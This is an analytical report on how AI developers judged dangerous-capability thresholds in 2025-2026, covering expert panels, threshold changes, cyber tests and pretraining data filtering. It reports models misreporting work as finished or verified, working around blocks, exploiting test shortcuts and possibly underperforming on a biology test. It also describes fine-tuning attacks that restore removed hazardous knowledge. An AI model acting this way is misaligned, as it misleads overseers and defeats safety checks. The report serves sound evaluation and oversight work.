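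Small panels leave a lot of room for error even when their members agree. Suppose Anthropic had picked its experts at random from everyone qualified to judge. If none of three experts gives a model the top score, as many as 63% of all qualified experts might still do so, at 95% confidence. With ten experts, the figure is 26%. The three chemists disagreed, with ratings of the same model ranging from no help at all to the level of a knowledgeable specialist.

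More experts would narrow this uncertainty but wouldn't remove errors they share. In the tests of Mythos 5, some red-teamers graded the feasibility of scenarios they had guided themselves, which might have made them too generous. Specialists might also underrate a model because they overvalue skills that took them years to learn. Brent and McKelvey warn that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. A single case shows that a determined person can get past the barrier, but not how often this happens.

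Expert assessments are more convincing when they identify a particular fault. If several reviewers see a model notice a flaw in a plan and carry out the plan anyway, the model clearly has that problem, at least with that kind of prompting. It is much less safe to conclude from a list of faults that the model can't replace a specialist, because a different team might work around them. Anthropic expects better prompting and software to reduce some of the faults in Mythos 5, such as invented citations and a tendency to forget constraints during long sessions. It made no such prediction about weak ideas or poor judgement, the faults that matter most to its finding.

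The outside reviewers also suspected that Anthropic hadn't drawn out Mythos 5.1's full ability on the RNA test. People could spend two to three hours on the task, and the reviewers estimated their wages at $150 to $250 an hour. The model had a budget of a million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), worth about $50. Counting everything, the reviewers estimated that people had between two and ten times the model's resources.

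Earlier results give this suspicion some support. When Anthropic gave Mythos 5 twice as many tokens, up to 24 hours instead of two, and eight reports on previous attempts, the model improved on every measure except overall prediction. The reports may explain more of the improvement than the extra budget, so the experiment doesn't show how much a bigger budget alone would raise the score.

Anthropic had METR test Mythos 5.1 before release as part of its assessment of automated AI research, but disclosed no comparable outside assessment of chemical and biological risks. Outside experts took part in the red-teaming, but no independent organisation examined the evidence as a whole and published its own view of the conclusion. The reviewers thought this was needed because the evidence was so subjective, and noted that SecureBio had already done it for one of Anthropic's Risk Reports. They also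 noted that Anthropic had apparently introduced no new automated test for CB-2 since late May. Expert panels take time to assemble, and the reviewers worried that they would become impractical as models improved faster and companies had less time to test each one.

### The change in the CB-2 threshold

Anthropic's judgement about Mythos 5 also depended on a recent change in the wording of the CB-2 threshold. Until May 2026, a model reached CB-2 if it could "significantly help" attackers such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing to develop novel weapons. Now the model has to "functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise that is the main barrier to developing them. A model that halved the time a team needed would meet the old wording, but not the new one if the team still had to recruit a world-leading specialist.

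Anthropic said the new threshold would better track the threat it was concerned about. ConductAtlas, a website that records changes to companies' policies, reports in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* that Anthropic called the change a clarification, not a substantive revision.

There is a reasonable case for the new wording, which specifies the obstacle that a model would have to remove. The old wording might have covered models that made little difference to whether an attack was possible, because almost any good research assistant significantly helps a team of biologists. One part of the definition also became easier to meet. In February, Anthropic's concern was weapons far more damaging than COVID-19, but the current threshold covers weapons with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19.

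But the change seems to be more than a clarification. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet provide uplift to well-resourced actors producing novel weapons. In June it said that Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The claim that supported the February finding was not true of Mythos 5, but the model stayed below the threshold because the threshold now required something else.

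The new wording took effect on 26 May, and Anthropic had published the Mythos 5 system card by 11 June. The company had probably seen some of the model's results by 26 May, but the timing doesn't prove that it changed the threshold to keep Mythos 5 below it.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), accepts that replacing scarce experts is a reasonable main scenario, but worries that the new threshold ignores other ways a model could help. He accuses Anthropic of moving the goalposts on Mythos 5 while taking the danger seriously enough to impose very strict biology filters. He expects AI companies to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to add protections if a model seems dangerous without crossing it. This may lead to sensible decisions, but it removes much of the point of setting a threshold in advance, since a company about to release a valuable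 model is poorly placed to decide which results should count.

Mowshowitz accepts some revisions, since a company that could never loosen its rules would have little reason to write strict ones. But he wants a much higher bar for changing them, especially when a release is pending. A developer could meet much of this objection by judging each new model against both the old and new wording for a while. Readers could then see whether a model had passed only because the definition had changed.

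### Judging whether AI can do AI research

Anthropic faced a similar problem earlier with its threshold for automated AI research. On 10 February 2026, it found that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but conceded that ruling out the capability was increasingly difficult and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

By the time of its February Risk Report, most of Anthropic's tests no longer helped it decide whether a model matched an entry-level researcher. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 came close to the maximum score on most tasks in one internal set. On another set, the model scored 0.613, and Anthropic would have ruled out a match only if the score had been below 0.6.

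Anthropic then relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. The company asked them whether Opus 4.6 would have a better than even chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher, given three months of work on the software and tools around it. It reported that none thought so. Staff said the model couldn't manage ambiguous tasks lasting a week and didn't know enough about the organisation to set priorities.

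The same employees estimated that the model had raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. The threshold also covers a doubling in the pace of AI progress, and its wording at the time could have meant a doubling of researchers' productivity. Under that reading, the median estimate would have put Opus 4.6 at the threshold. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in AI capabilities overall. The distinction is sensible because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for computing power.

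METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its finding that the risk was very low. Its main criticism was that the lowest probability staff could choose in a survey was "less than 50%". All 16 could have believed there was a 40% chance that the model met the threshold, and Anthropic would still have reported that none of them thought it did.

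Five of the 16 had first chosen a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been answering a different question or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question as intended. Anthropic did not follow up in the same way with people whose answers implied less risk, which could have biased the result towards finding the model safe. METR had no reason to think the company had put strong pressure on anyone, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

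The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Staff read in the title and introduction that the survey would help determine whether the model had reached the next safety level, and a key table covered capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that people can judge how much AI affects their work, because its controlled trials with software developers had shown that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get.

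Its other objection would apply even to a perfect survey. AI could speed up research dramatically without replacing every researcher, for example by running all the experiments while people choose the overall direction. Showing that a model can't take over an entry-level job therefore doesn't rule out the acceleration Anthropic is worried about.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a field of research. With only the evidence in the original report, METR would probably have disagreed. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review but did not, and it removed nothing from the text.

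METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of the survey, including the claim that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold. It also recommended larger and more neutral surveys and earlier indicators of progress. Anthropic's later assessments use a wider range of evidence. For Mythos 5, Anthropic searched 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version for mistakes that a competent employee wouldn't make. In 41 of these uses, the model stated an unchecked guess as fact, in 16 it reported work as finished or verified when it wasn't, and in nine it worked around a block instead of stopping.

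These examples are more informative than a survey answer, because readers can judge the mistakes for themselves. But Anthropic gave no comparable figures for its human staff. The reported failures seemed to Mowshowitz no worse than a junior employee's.

In its August Risk Report, Anthropic added a test called CoBench, which measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that the company's staff have already solved. Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an unreleased internal model scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. That figure is a judgement, and the test leaves out problems that Mythos Preview could already solve reliably, so a score doesn't represent a share of all research work. Still, anyone can see how far a model is from a stated mark, which isn't possible for CB-2. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic now rates the risk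 from automated research as low, up from very low in February, and is less confident in its rating.

Expert judgement deserves more weight for AI research thresholds than for biological ones. Anthropic's researchers use its models every day on the kind of work the AI research threshold describes, so they find out when they have misjudged one. In biology, nobody can ethically test whether a model helps a team build a novel weapon. The absence of attacks is also weak evidence that models can't help, because very few people attempt one.

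### Warning levels below the threshold

One proposal would reduce the reliance on judgement by adding warning levels between CB-1 and CB-2, which would remain as red lines. Showing that a model has crossed CB-2 requires evidence that it could help a team through the whole process of developing a weapon, whereas a developer can argue that it hasn't by pointing to one weak or uncertain step. Developers can't test the whole process, so a developer acting in good faith will tend to find that its model is below the threshold.

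A warning level would instead apply to a single bottleneck, such as the time a team needs to produce a workable plan or the amount of expert correction the plan requires. The developer would commit in advance to a level of improvement that triggers extra protection. Once a model reached that level, the developer would have to justify not adding the protection.

The Mythos 5 crop exercise shows both the appeal and the difficulty of using a trigger based on time saved. Teams with the model did in two days what graders estimated would take 72.5 working days without AI, a speedup of about 36 times that would have set off almost any such trigger. But no team did the task without the model, so the speedup depends on an expert estimate. Measuring it would require a control group, which the developer would have to pay for with each important release.

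Someone also has to decide where to set the triggers. If they are too low, ordinary improvements in models' ability to help scientists will set them off, and legitimate researchers will lose access to useful tools. If they are too high, they add little to the existing thresholds. Removing one bottleneck may also make little difference to the risk if another still stops every attacker. The proposal leaves the exact levels to specialists, so some of the expert judgement would happen earlier, before anyone has seen a particular model's results. That would still be an improvement, because it is harder to favour a model without knowing how it has done.

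A developer could rewrite warning levels as easily as Anthropic rewrote CB-2. Anthropic has also been moving away from fixed triggers. According to the notes in *Section 2*, its February 2026 policy puts less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out and more on assessing risk overall. That approach allowed the company to restrict Mythos 5's biology abilities without finding that the model had crossed CB-2. A warning level would have required roughly the same restriction, whereas Anthropic could have chosen not to impose it without breaking a commitment about CB-2.

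## What developers decided at release, 2025 to 2026

A developer that releases a frontier model has to take a position on its dangerous capabilities, even if the evidence is thin. In early 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI placed their models below the threshold for helping a novice make a biological weapon. By August, neither company would say that about its best model. Neither had shown that its model could give such help, but because they were unsure, both added safeguards.

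These decisions are observational evidence. A company's wording depends on its test results, but also on what its policy requires, which safeguards it has ready and the consequences of a delay. Successive decisions also aren't independent, because largely the same people make them using largely the same tests. For both reasons, ten cautious announcements aren't ten separate measurements of danger. The decisions are better evidence of how long developers could sustain the inability argument under their own rules, and of what they did once they couldn't.

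### How developers worded their decisions

A developer that places a model *below* a threshold is making the inability argument. If it says it *cannot rule out* that the model has reached the threshold, it no longer makes that argument, but it isn't claiming that the model has reached the threshold either. A developer that *treats a model as above* the threshold applies the protections for that level, whatever it believes about the model's capabilities. Only a statement that the model *meets* the threshold is a finding about what the model can do. The same model often gets more than one of these labels, because "cannot rule out" describes the evidence, while "treated as above" describes the developer's decision.

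| Model | Date | Domain | Developer's wording, in brief | Kind | Protections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | Weapons | Does not need ASL-3, though near-future models might | Below | ASL-2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Weapons | Not yet determined whether it needs ASL-3 | Cannot rule out; treated as above | ASL-3 |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | Biology, High | No "definitive evidence", but High as a precaution | Treated as above | Safeguards for High |
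| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 2025 | Weapons, uplift level 1 | Reached the alert threshold | Cannot rule out | Extra mitigations as a precaution |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Biology, High | Same as for ChatGPT agent | Treated as above | Safeguards for High |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | May 2026 | Biology and cybersecurity, High | Treated as High in both | Treated as above | Safeguards for High in both |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Novel weapons, CB-2 | Below, but much less clearly than earlier models | Below | Strict biology filters |
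| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | Cybersecurity, Critical | Unable to complete attacks on hardened targets alone | Below | Safeguards for High |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August 2026 | Cybersecurity, Critical | "Cannot rule out" | Cannot rule out | Tighter internal security; a pause for work that fell short of it |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Cybersecurity, Critical | Meets the threshold | Meets | Live monitoring; limited access to advanced cyber abilities |
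| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Biology, High | "Precautionarily" High | Treated as above | Safeguards for High |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Biology, Critical | Crossed none of four test thresholds | Below | Safeguards for High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | Cybersecurity, Critical; biology and AI self-improvement, High | Meets all three | Meets | OpenAI's "strongest safeguards yet" |

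In biology, OpenAI's assessment of its models went from "below" the threshold to "treated as above" it by July 2025, then barely changed for more than a year. In cybersecurity, its assessment went from "below" the Critical threshold to "meets" it in 54 days. Much of the difference comes from what researchers can test. They can have a model attack a real browser in a laboratory and see whether it breaks in, but they can't ask novices to make a dangerous pathogen, so the evidence in biology stays indirect however good the models get.

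The labels are also less precise than they look in a table. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that the model "reaches" High in biology, and a few paragraphs later that it was treating the model as High as a precaution. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI wrote simply that the model met the threshold, but this firmer wording doesn't seem to reflect stronger evidence. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that results on the tests for High in biology had fallen slightly, and SecureBio found no distinct increase in biological capability.

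### Claude Opus 4

In February 2025, OpenAI warned in the system card for deep research, a tool that compiles long reports from the web, that its models were on the cusp of being able to help novices create known biological threats. The same month, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7 after determining that it didn't need ASL-3 protections, but warned that models in the near future might need them.

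Anthropic's policy required the stronger protections unless the company could show that a model was far enough below the threshold. The inability argument could therefore fail even if no one had shown that the model was dangerous.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 while stating that it had not determined whether the model needed those protections. It said that its policy allowed it to apply a higher standard even when it was unsure the standard was necessary, and that starting early would let it test and refine the protections before it depended on them. Testing them early would have been useful even with a harmless model, so the decision is weak evidence that Opus 4 was dangerous. The uplift trial, which put the model just under Anthropic's limit, is better evidence that the doubt was real.

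Under ASL-2, Anthropic trained models to refuse dangerous requests and guarded against opportunistic theft of the weights, the numbers that make up a model. Under ASL-3, it added classifiers that screen conversations in real time, a bounty for people who find ways past them, and more than 100 security controls aimed at sophisticated non-state attackers. One control limits how fast data can leave the systems that store the weights. Because the files are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them out at that speed, which gives Anthropic a chance to notice.

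Anthropic designed the deployment measures to stop the model from giving extended help with a whole weapons project, not from giving single facts that anyone can look up. The company expected people to find new ways around the safeguards and planned to respond quickly when they did.

Anthropic still relied on an inability argument in this decision, but at a higher level, ruling out that Opus 4 needed anything stronger than ASL-3. It also said it might relax the protections if further testing showed that the model was below the threshold. But by September 2026 it had placed a newer model, Mythos 5.1, above CB-1.

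### ChatGPT agent and the models after it

Two months after Opus 4, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web, run code and access a user's other applications. It belonged to the same family as o3, which OpenAI had placed below High in April. OpenAI treated the agent as High in biology and chemistry and activated the safeguards for that level, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

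Three weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5, and the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) repeated the explanation word for word. OpenAI then extended the policy to cheaper models. According to the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), GPT-5.5 Instant was the first of its fast everyday models that OpenAI treated as High in either biology or cybersecurity.

OpenAI's cybersecurity decision about GPT-5.5 Instant followed an inability argument unusually closely. OpenAI ships the model at low reasoning effort, which limits how long it reasons before answering, but based the decision on its results at very high effort. Even at that effort, it did worse than the larger GPT-5.5 Thinking. If OpenAI had tested only the setting customers would get, it might have placed the model below High.

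OpenAI was still calling its biology decision a precaution in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra exceeded the company's marks on three of four tests of laboratory knowledge, but OpenAI added that further trials in real laboratories "may ultimately change this conclusion". The model passed one of those three tests only because OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer. This raised its score on questions about hands-on knowledge from 63% to 90%, against a mark of 80%.

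Counting refusals this way is right when the aim is to rule out a capability, since a refusal may hide knowledge, but it is a poor way to show that the model has the knowledge. The result can therefore justify treating a model as High even though it doesn't show that the model is High.

### Precaution and findings of danger

A developer can rationally treat a model as dangerous while believing that it probably isn't. Let *p* be the chance that the model has crossed the threshold, *H* the expected harm that safeguards would prevent if it has, and *C* the cost of applying them. Safeguards are worth applying when

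*p* × *H* > *C*

If *H* is 100 times *C*, the safeguards are worthwhile when *p* exceeds 1%. A developer that puts the chance at 5% should apply them, even though it thinks the model is 95% likely to be below the threshold. The public can infer from "Treated as High" that *p* is above some break-even point, but not where that point is.

The break-even chance also falls once a developer has built the protections. Building its ASL-3 protections before May 2025 was expensive for Anthropic, but extending them to the next model cost much less. If *C* falls tenfold, the break-even chance in this example falls to 0.1%. Later precautionary decisions are therefore weaker evidence about the model than the early ones were.

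Under their policies, the companies didn't need proof that AI can already help novices make biological weapons before adding safeguards, and waiting for proof would have meant releasing the models unprotected in the meantime. The announcements are therefore not admissions that AI can give such help, and the lack of proof is not a reason to dismiss them as publicity.

Precautionary safeguards have drawbacks. Anthropic acknowledged that its classifiers would sometimes block legitimate questions. A company that has already applied the safeguards may also leave open whether its model is dangerous, because it has less reason to pay for an expensive laboratory trial that would settle the question. That uncertainty is tolerable as long as the safeguards work, but if they fail, nobody knows how much danger the public faces.

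### GPT-6 Astra reaches Critical

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card*, published on 9 July 2026, contained a plain inability argument. The company treated GPT-5.6 Sol, its new flagship, as High in cybersecurity but below Critical. OpenAI reported that Sol could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but, in testing, could not carry out complete attacks without human help on hardened targets, meaning systems set up to resist intrusion.

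Less than a month later, OpenAI could no longer make this argument for its next model, Astra. On 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical for the forthcoming model. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, after several days of internal results and some expert assessments. It restricted network access, strengthened the protection of the weights, monitored every use of Astra as an agent, and paused internal work that didn't meet the new security rules.

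On 1 September, OpenAI said that Astra met the threshold. A model meets it by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems on its own, or by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests models on exploiting 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. OpenAI discounted this result because Astra might have learned about the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw supplied, then recalled another published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

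The most persuasive tests had no known solutions. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal and ordinary research tools, then supervised for safety without offering ideas. Astra could run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. After 29 hours it broke out of a widely used browser, although the experts later found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra adapted the attack to the public version in another 12 hours. It also took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours. A working exploit proves that the model can carry out such an attack, whatever doubts remain about elicitation.

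The outside evidence was more mixed. The security firm Irregular ran Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on Hard challenges rose from 17% to 39%, but that neither model solved any Elite challenges. Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to "many" hardened systems, and the expert-led tests covered a browser and an operating system. A company that wanted to classify its model below Critical could have cited the word "many" or Irregular's results. Given the doubt, OpenAI chose the more protective classification, though the finding still rested on its own judgement.

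OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. In tests, Astra refused 91.5% of prompts designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI added monitors to catch harmful actions by users or by the model itself, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI now based its case for release on the safeguards, and it released the model on 3 September after judging that they sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm.

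### The UK institute's test

Three months later, an outside test gave OpenAI's finding stronger support. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes attacks on a simulated company network called Zero Energy, the hardest the institute has built. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an easier simulation of a small, weakly defended network. Zero Energy had stronger security and, unlike the earlier network, no route that its designers had planted for the model to find.

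AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
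| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in twelve independent runs imply, with 95% confidence, that the true success rate under the same conditions is at least 78%.

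Those conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Removing the safeguards was the right choice for a test of capability, so the absence of defenders and the setup error matter more. A real security team might have noticed an intruder that spent 15 hours in the network, so the result doesn't show that GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a well-defended company.

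But it leaves very little of the inability argument. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier networks. AISI concluded that the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both.

The test also supports OpenAI's earlier claim about GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt on a network that OpenAI could not have prepared it for. The inability argument of July 2026 seems to have been correct, but it was no use for the next model, which OpenAI released 56 days later.

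OpenAI's judgements about AI research changed almost as quickly. In May, it judged that GPT-5.5 Instant had no plausible chance of reaching High in AI self-improvement. In September, it also placed GPT-6 Astra below High, partly because the model solved 78% of a set of bugs from the company's own experiments, which was below the required score. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, 75 days after the card for GPT-6 Astra, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra met the threshold. These judgements don't contradict each other, because they concern different models, but a company that waits for the inability argument to fail before it builds safeguards may have only weeks to build them.

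### Google, xAI, Meta and Chinese developers

Google DeepMind can use its alert thresholds to report formally that it cannot rule out a critical capability. In 2025, the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks and that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for help with weapons. It added mitigations to Deep Think as a precaution while it studied whether the model had also reached the critical level. In November 2025, it reported that Gemini 3 Pro had reached none of its critical levels. Google was therefore still arguing from inability after OpenAI and Anthropic had stopped doing so about novices and known weapons.

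The comparison is inexact because Google's weapons level and Anthropic's CB-1 measure different things. The same model could be below Google's level and above Anthropic's.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, took a different approach in its risk management framework of August 2025. It set a limit on behaviour, under which a model should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests. A very capable model can pass by refusing, so this is a standard for safeguards and doesn't depend on inability. The company also put filters for biological and chemical weapons on its Grok 4 model.

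Meta's February 2025 framework bases decisions about development and release on a model's capabilities. The company committed to stop developing any model that would uniquely enable one of the catastrophic scenarios listed in the framework, and not to release any model that would significantly help bring one about. A model's inability to cause such harm mattered more to Meta than to developers of closed models because Meta published the weights of its Llama models.

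Leading Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba also publish weights, but none of the twelve companies on METR's list of safety policies is Chinese. The closest Chinese counterpart to these decisions came from a research institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory, which in July 2025 tested recent Chinese and Western models against a framework it had developed with the consultancy Concordia AI. None of the models had crossed the framework's red lines, but the laboratory could not rule out that most were in the yellow zone, its warning range, for biological and chemical risks. Developers of open-weight models can't address such a finding by running classifiers on their own servers, because users can run the models elsewhere.

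### Where developers still claim inability

By late 2026, developers were using the inability argument in biology only for the highest thresholds. Anthropic still placed its models below CB-2, based on expert judgement, and OpenAI still placed its models below Critical.

OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat GPT-6 Astra as Critical because the model did not cross the threshold on any of four proxy tasks in biological design. In each task, the model had to predict the results of real experiments, such as how changes to a protein affect what it does. Three of the four tasks used unpublished data, and OpenAI also ran a helpful-only version of the model on some of the tasks.

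Astra came closest to the mark on a test of whether modified virus shells, of a kind used in gene therapy, would assemble properly. It scored 0.528 against a mark of 0.600, so a 14% improvement from better elicitation would have put it above the mark. However, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 0.529, which suggests that general progress between the two models hadn't helped on this task. On two of the other tests, Astra scored about 0.4 against marks of 0.60 and 0.75, which leaves much more room for error.

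OpenAI acknowledged that these evaluations give only a lower bound on what a model can do. The argument also assumes that a model able to help an expert create a novel threat would pass at least one of the four tests. That is plausible for threats that depend on designing proteins, but a model might help most by choosing a good idea or planning the laboratory work. OpenAI lists both among the bottlenecks it is still developing scenarios for.

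Mowshowitz doubted that GPT-6.2 Astra deserved a Critical rating in biology, but he was not confident. He would have worried more if OpenAI had not already rated the model Critical in cybersecurity. Some of the safeguards for that rating, such as closer monitoring and tighter security for the weights, also reduce biological risk, though a classifier that looks for cyberattacks does not.

### Companies that mark their own work

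One objection to all these decisions is that each company writes the thresholds, chooses the tests, sets the pass marks and judges the results itself. Anthropic's rewording of CB-2 shortly before it released Mythos 5 is the clearest example of the problem, but OpenAI's tests for its Critical threshold in biology raise the same concern.

OpenAI placed Astra below that threshold and, in the same system card, retired two of its three earlier tests for the threshold. It set cutoffs for the replacement tests after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, but it called the cutoffs preliminary and acknowledged that they were difficult to set. Astra would have crossed the cutoff for the virus shell test if OpenAI had set it at 0.5.

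OpenAI had reasonable grounds for the change. One of the retired tests scored DNA designs against another program's predictions, so a model could do well by copying that program's mistakes. In the other, the model had to pick out proteins that bind to a target from groups of five, and some development versions inferred from the name of a file setting that each group contained only one such protein. OpenAI had begun work on replacements before it tested Astra, and it published Astra's scores on the old tests too. Astra scored far below both of the old marks, so the switch didn't change the outcome.

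One of those low scores is still suspect. Astra scored 0% on the protein-binding test, where GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6%. If naming the one true binder was enough to earn credit, random guessing would have scored about 20%. A score that far below chance probably reflects how the model approached the question more than what it knows about proteins, so it would be poor evidence of inability.

Outside testing partly answers the objection, because it led OpenAI to change a model before release. SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused requests on its DNA-screening test when the separate classifiers were off. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all of them. But SecureBio's findings covered test scores and refusals, and OpenAI alone decided what they meant for its thresholds.

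Companies have also made findings against their commercial interests. OpenAI rated Astra Critical, delayed its release, restricted access to its most valuable cyber abilities, and warned customers that the new checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. A company that wanted only to protect its sales would have preferred a lower rating. A Critical rating does advertise a model's power, which weakens this argument a little, but publicity hardly explains why a company would pause its own research. It makes sense to trust a developer's report of a dangerous capability more than a report of its absence, because only a report of absence allows the developer to release the model without further expense.

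### What the EU code asks

In Europe, companies no longer write all the rules themselves. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to comply with the AI Act. Developers who follow its safety chapter define risk tiers in advance and leave a safety margin, because tests may miss some of a model's abilities, the model may become more capable after the assessment, and people may get around its safeguards. They may go ahead only if the risk is acceptable with that margin included.

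A developer that can't rule out that its model has crossed a capability threshold can't rely on the model's inability in its safety case. It has to strengthen the safeguards and reassess the risk, or restrict or withhold the model. Under the EU's code of practice, developers still choose their own risk tiers but have to justify them to the AI Office. Signing the code is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined.

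## Experiments in keeping dangerous knowledge out of models

Developers have mostly looked for inability in models they had already trained. They could instead try to create it by training a model that is good at most things but lacks knowledge of weapons. If this worked, general ability could keep growing without undermining the inability argument.

### How filtering works

A language model learns most of its facts in pretraining, when it is trained to predict what comes next in an enormous collection of text. To filter the pretraining data, a developer deletes documents about a dangerous subject before training begins.

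The most thorough public experiment is by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*. They had a language model read scientific papers on hazardous biology and extract technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary writing. They then searched every training document for those terms and kept the roughly 91.6% that contained fewer than two. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, scored the other 8.4%, and the researchers deleted those that scored above a cutoff. This filtering added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

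They also tried a stricter filter that skipped the classifier and deleted everything the search had flagged. With a cutoff of 0.5, the classifier would have removed only 0.94% of pretraining documents, so if its scores are roughly accurate, most of what the stricter filter deleted was probably harmless.

To measure the effect of filtering, researchers train one model on filtered data and an otherwise identical model on unfiltered data, then compare them on questions about the dangerous subject and on general tests. O'Brien and colleagues used the biology questions from WMDP, which have four options each, so random guessing scores 25%. But always picking the longest answer scored 46%. They therefore dropped every question that three other models could all guess from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a harder version in which they never showed the model the options side by side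 and instead checked which answer it assigned the highest probability.

### What the filtered models lost

The models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion in a stage with more specialised text.

| Filter | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, options hidden | MMLU (general knowledge) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
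| Strict throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Strict, then classifier in the final stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

Filtering hardly changed the models' general ability. When the answer options were hidden, the filtered models did no better than guessing. On the multiple-choice version, they kept at least half of their lead over guessing, though test-taking tricks may account for some of that.

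O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on hazardous-biology papers. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models whose developers had suppressed the knowledge after training. This is still a small amount of training, about one part in 1,800 of the original data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the computing cost of such a run at about $50.

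O'Brien and colleagues reply that the data may be harder to get than the computing power. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and they think that collecting good fine-tuning data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. This argument is reasonable for novices but weaker for the expert teams that CB-2 assumes.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information included in their prompts. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of hazardous-biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract, because they had learned enough language and ordinary biology to understand it.

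It is also unclear how far the result applies to stronger models. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model scored 50% on the full set of WMDP biology questions, a test that the best models of the time had largely saturated. They kept knowledge of one subject out of a weak model, whereas a developer near a threshold needs to keep it out of a model that can work out missing knowledge for itself.

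### Anthropic's experiment and larger models

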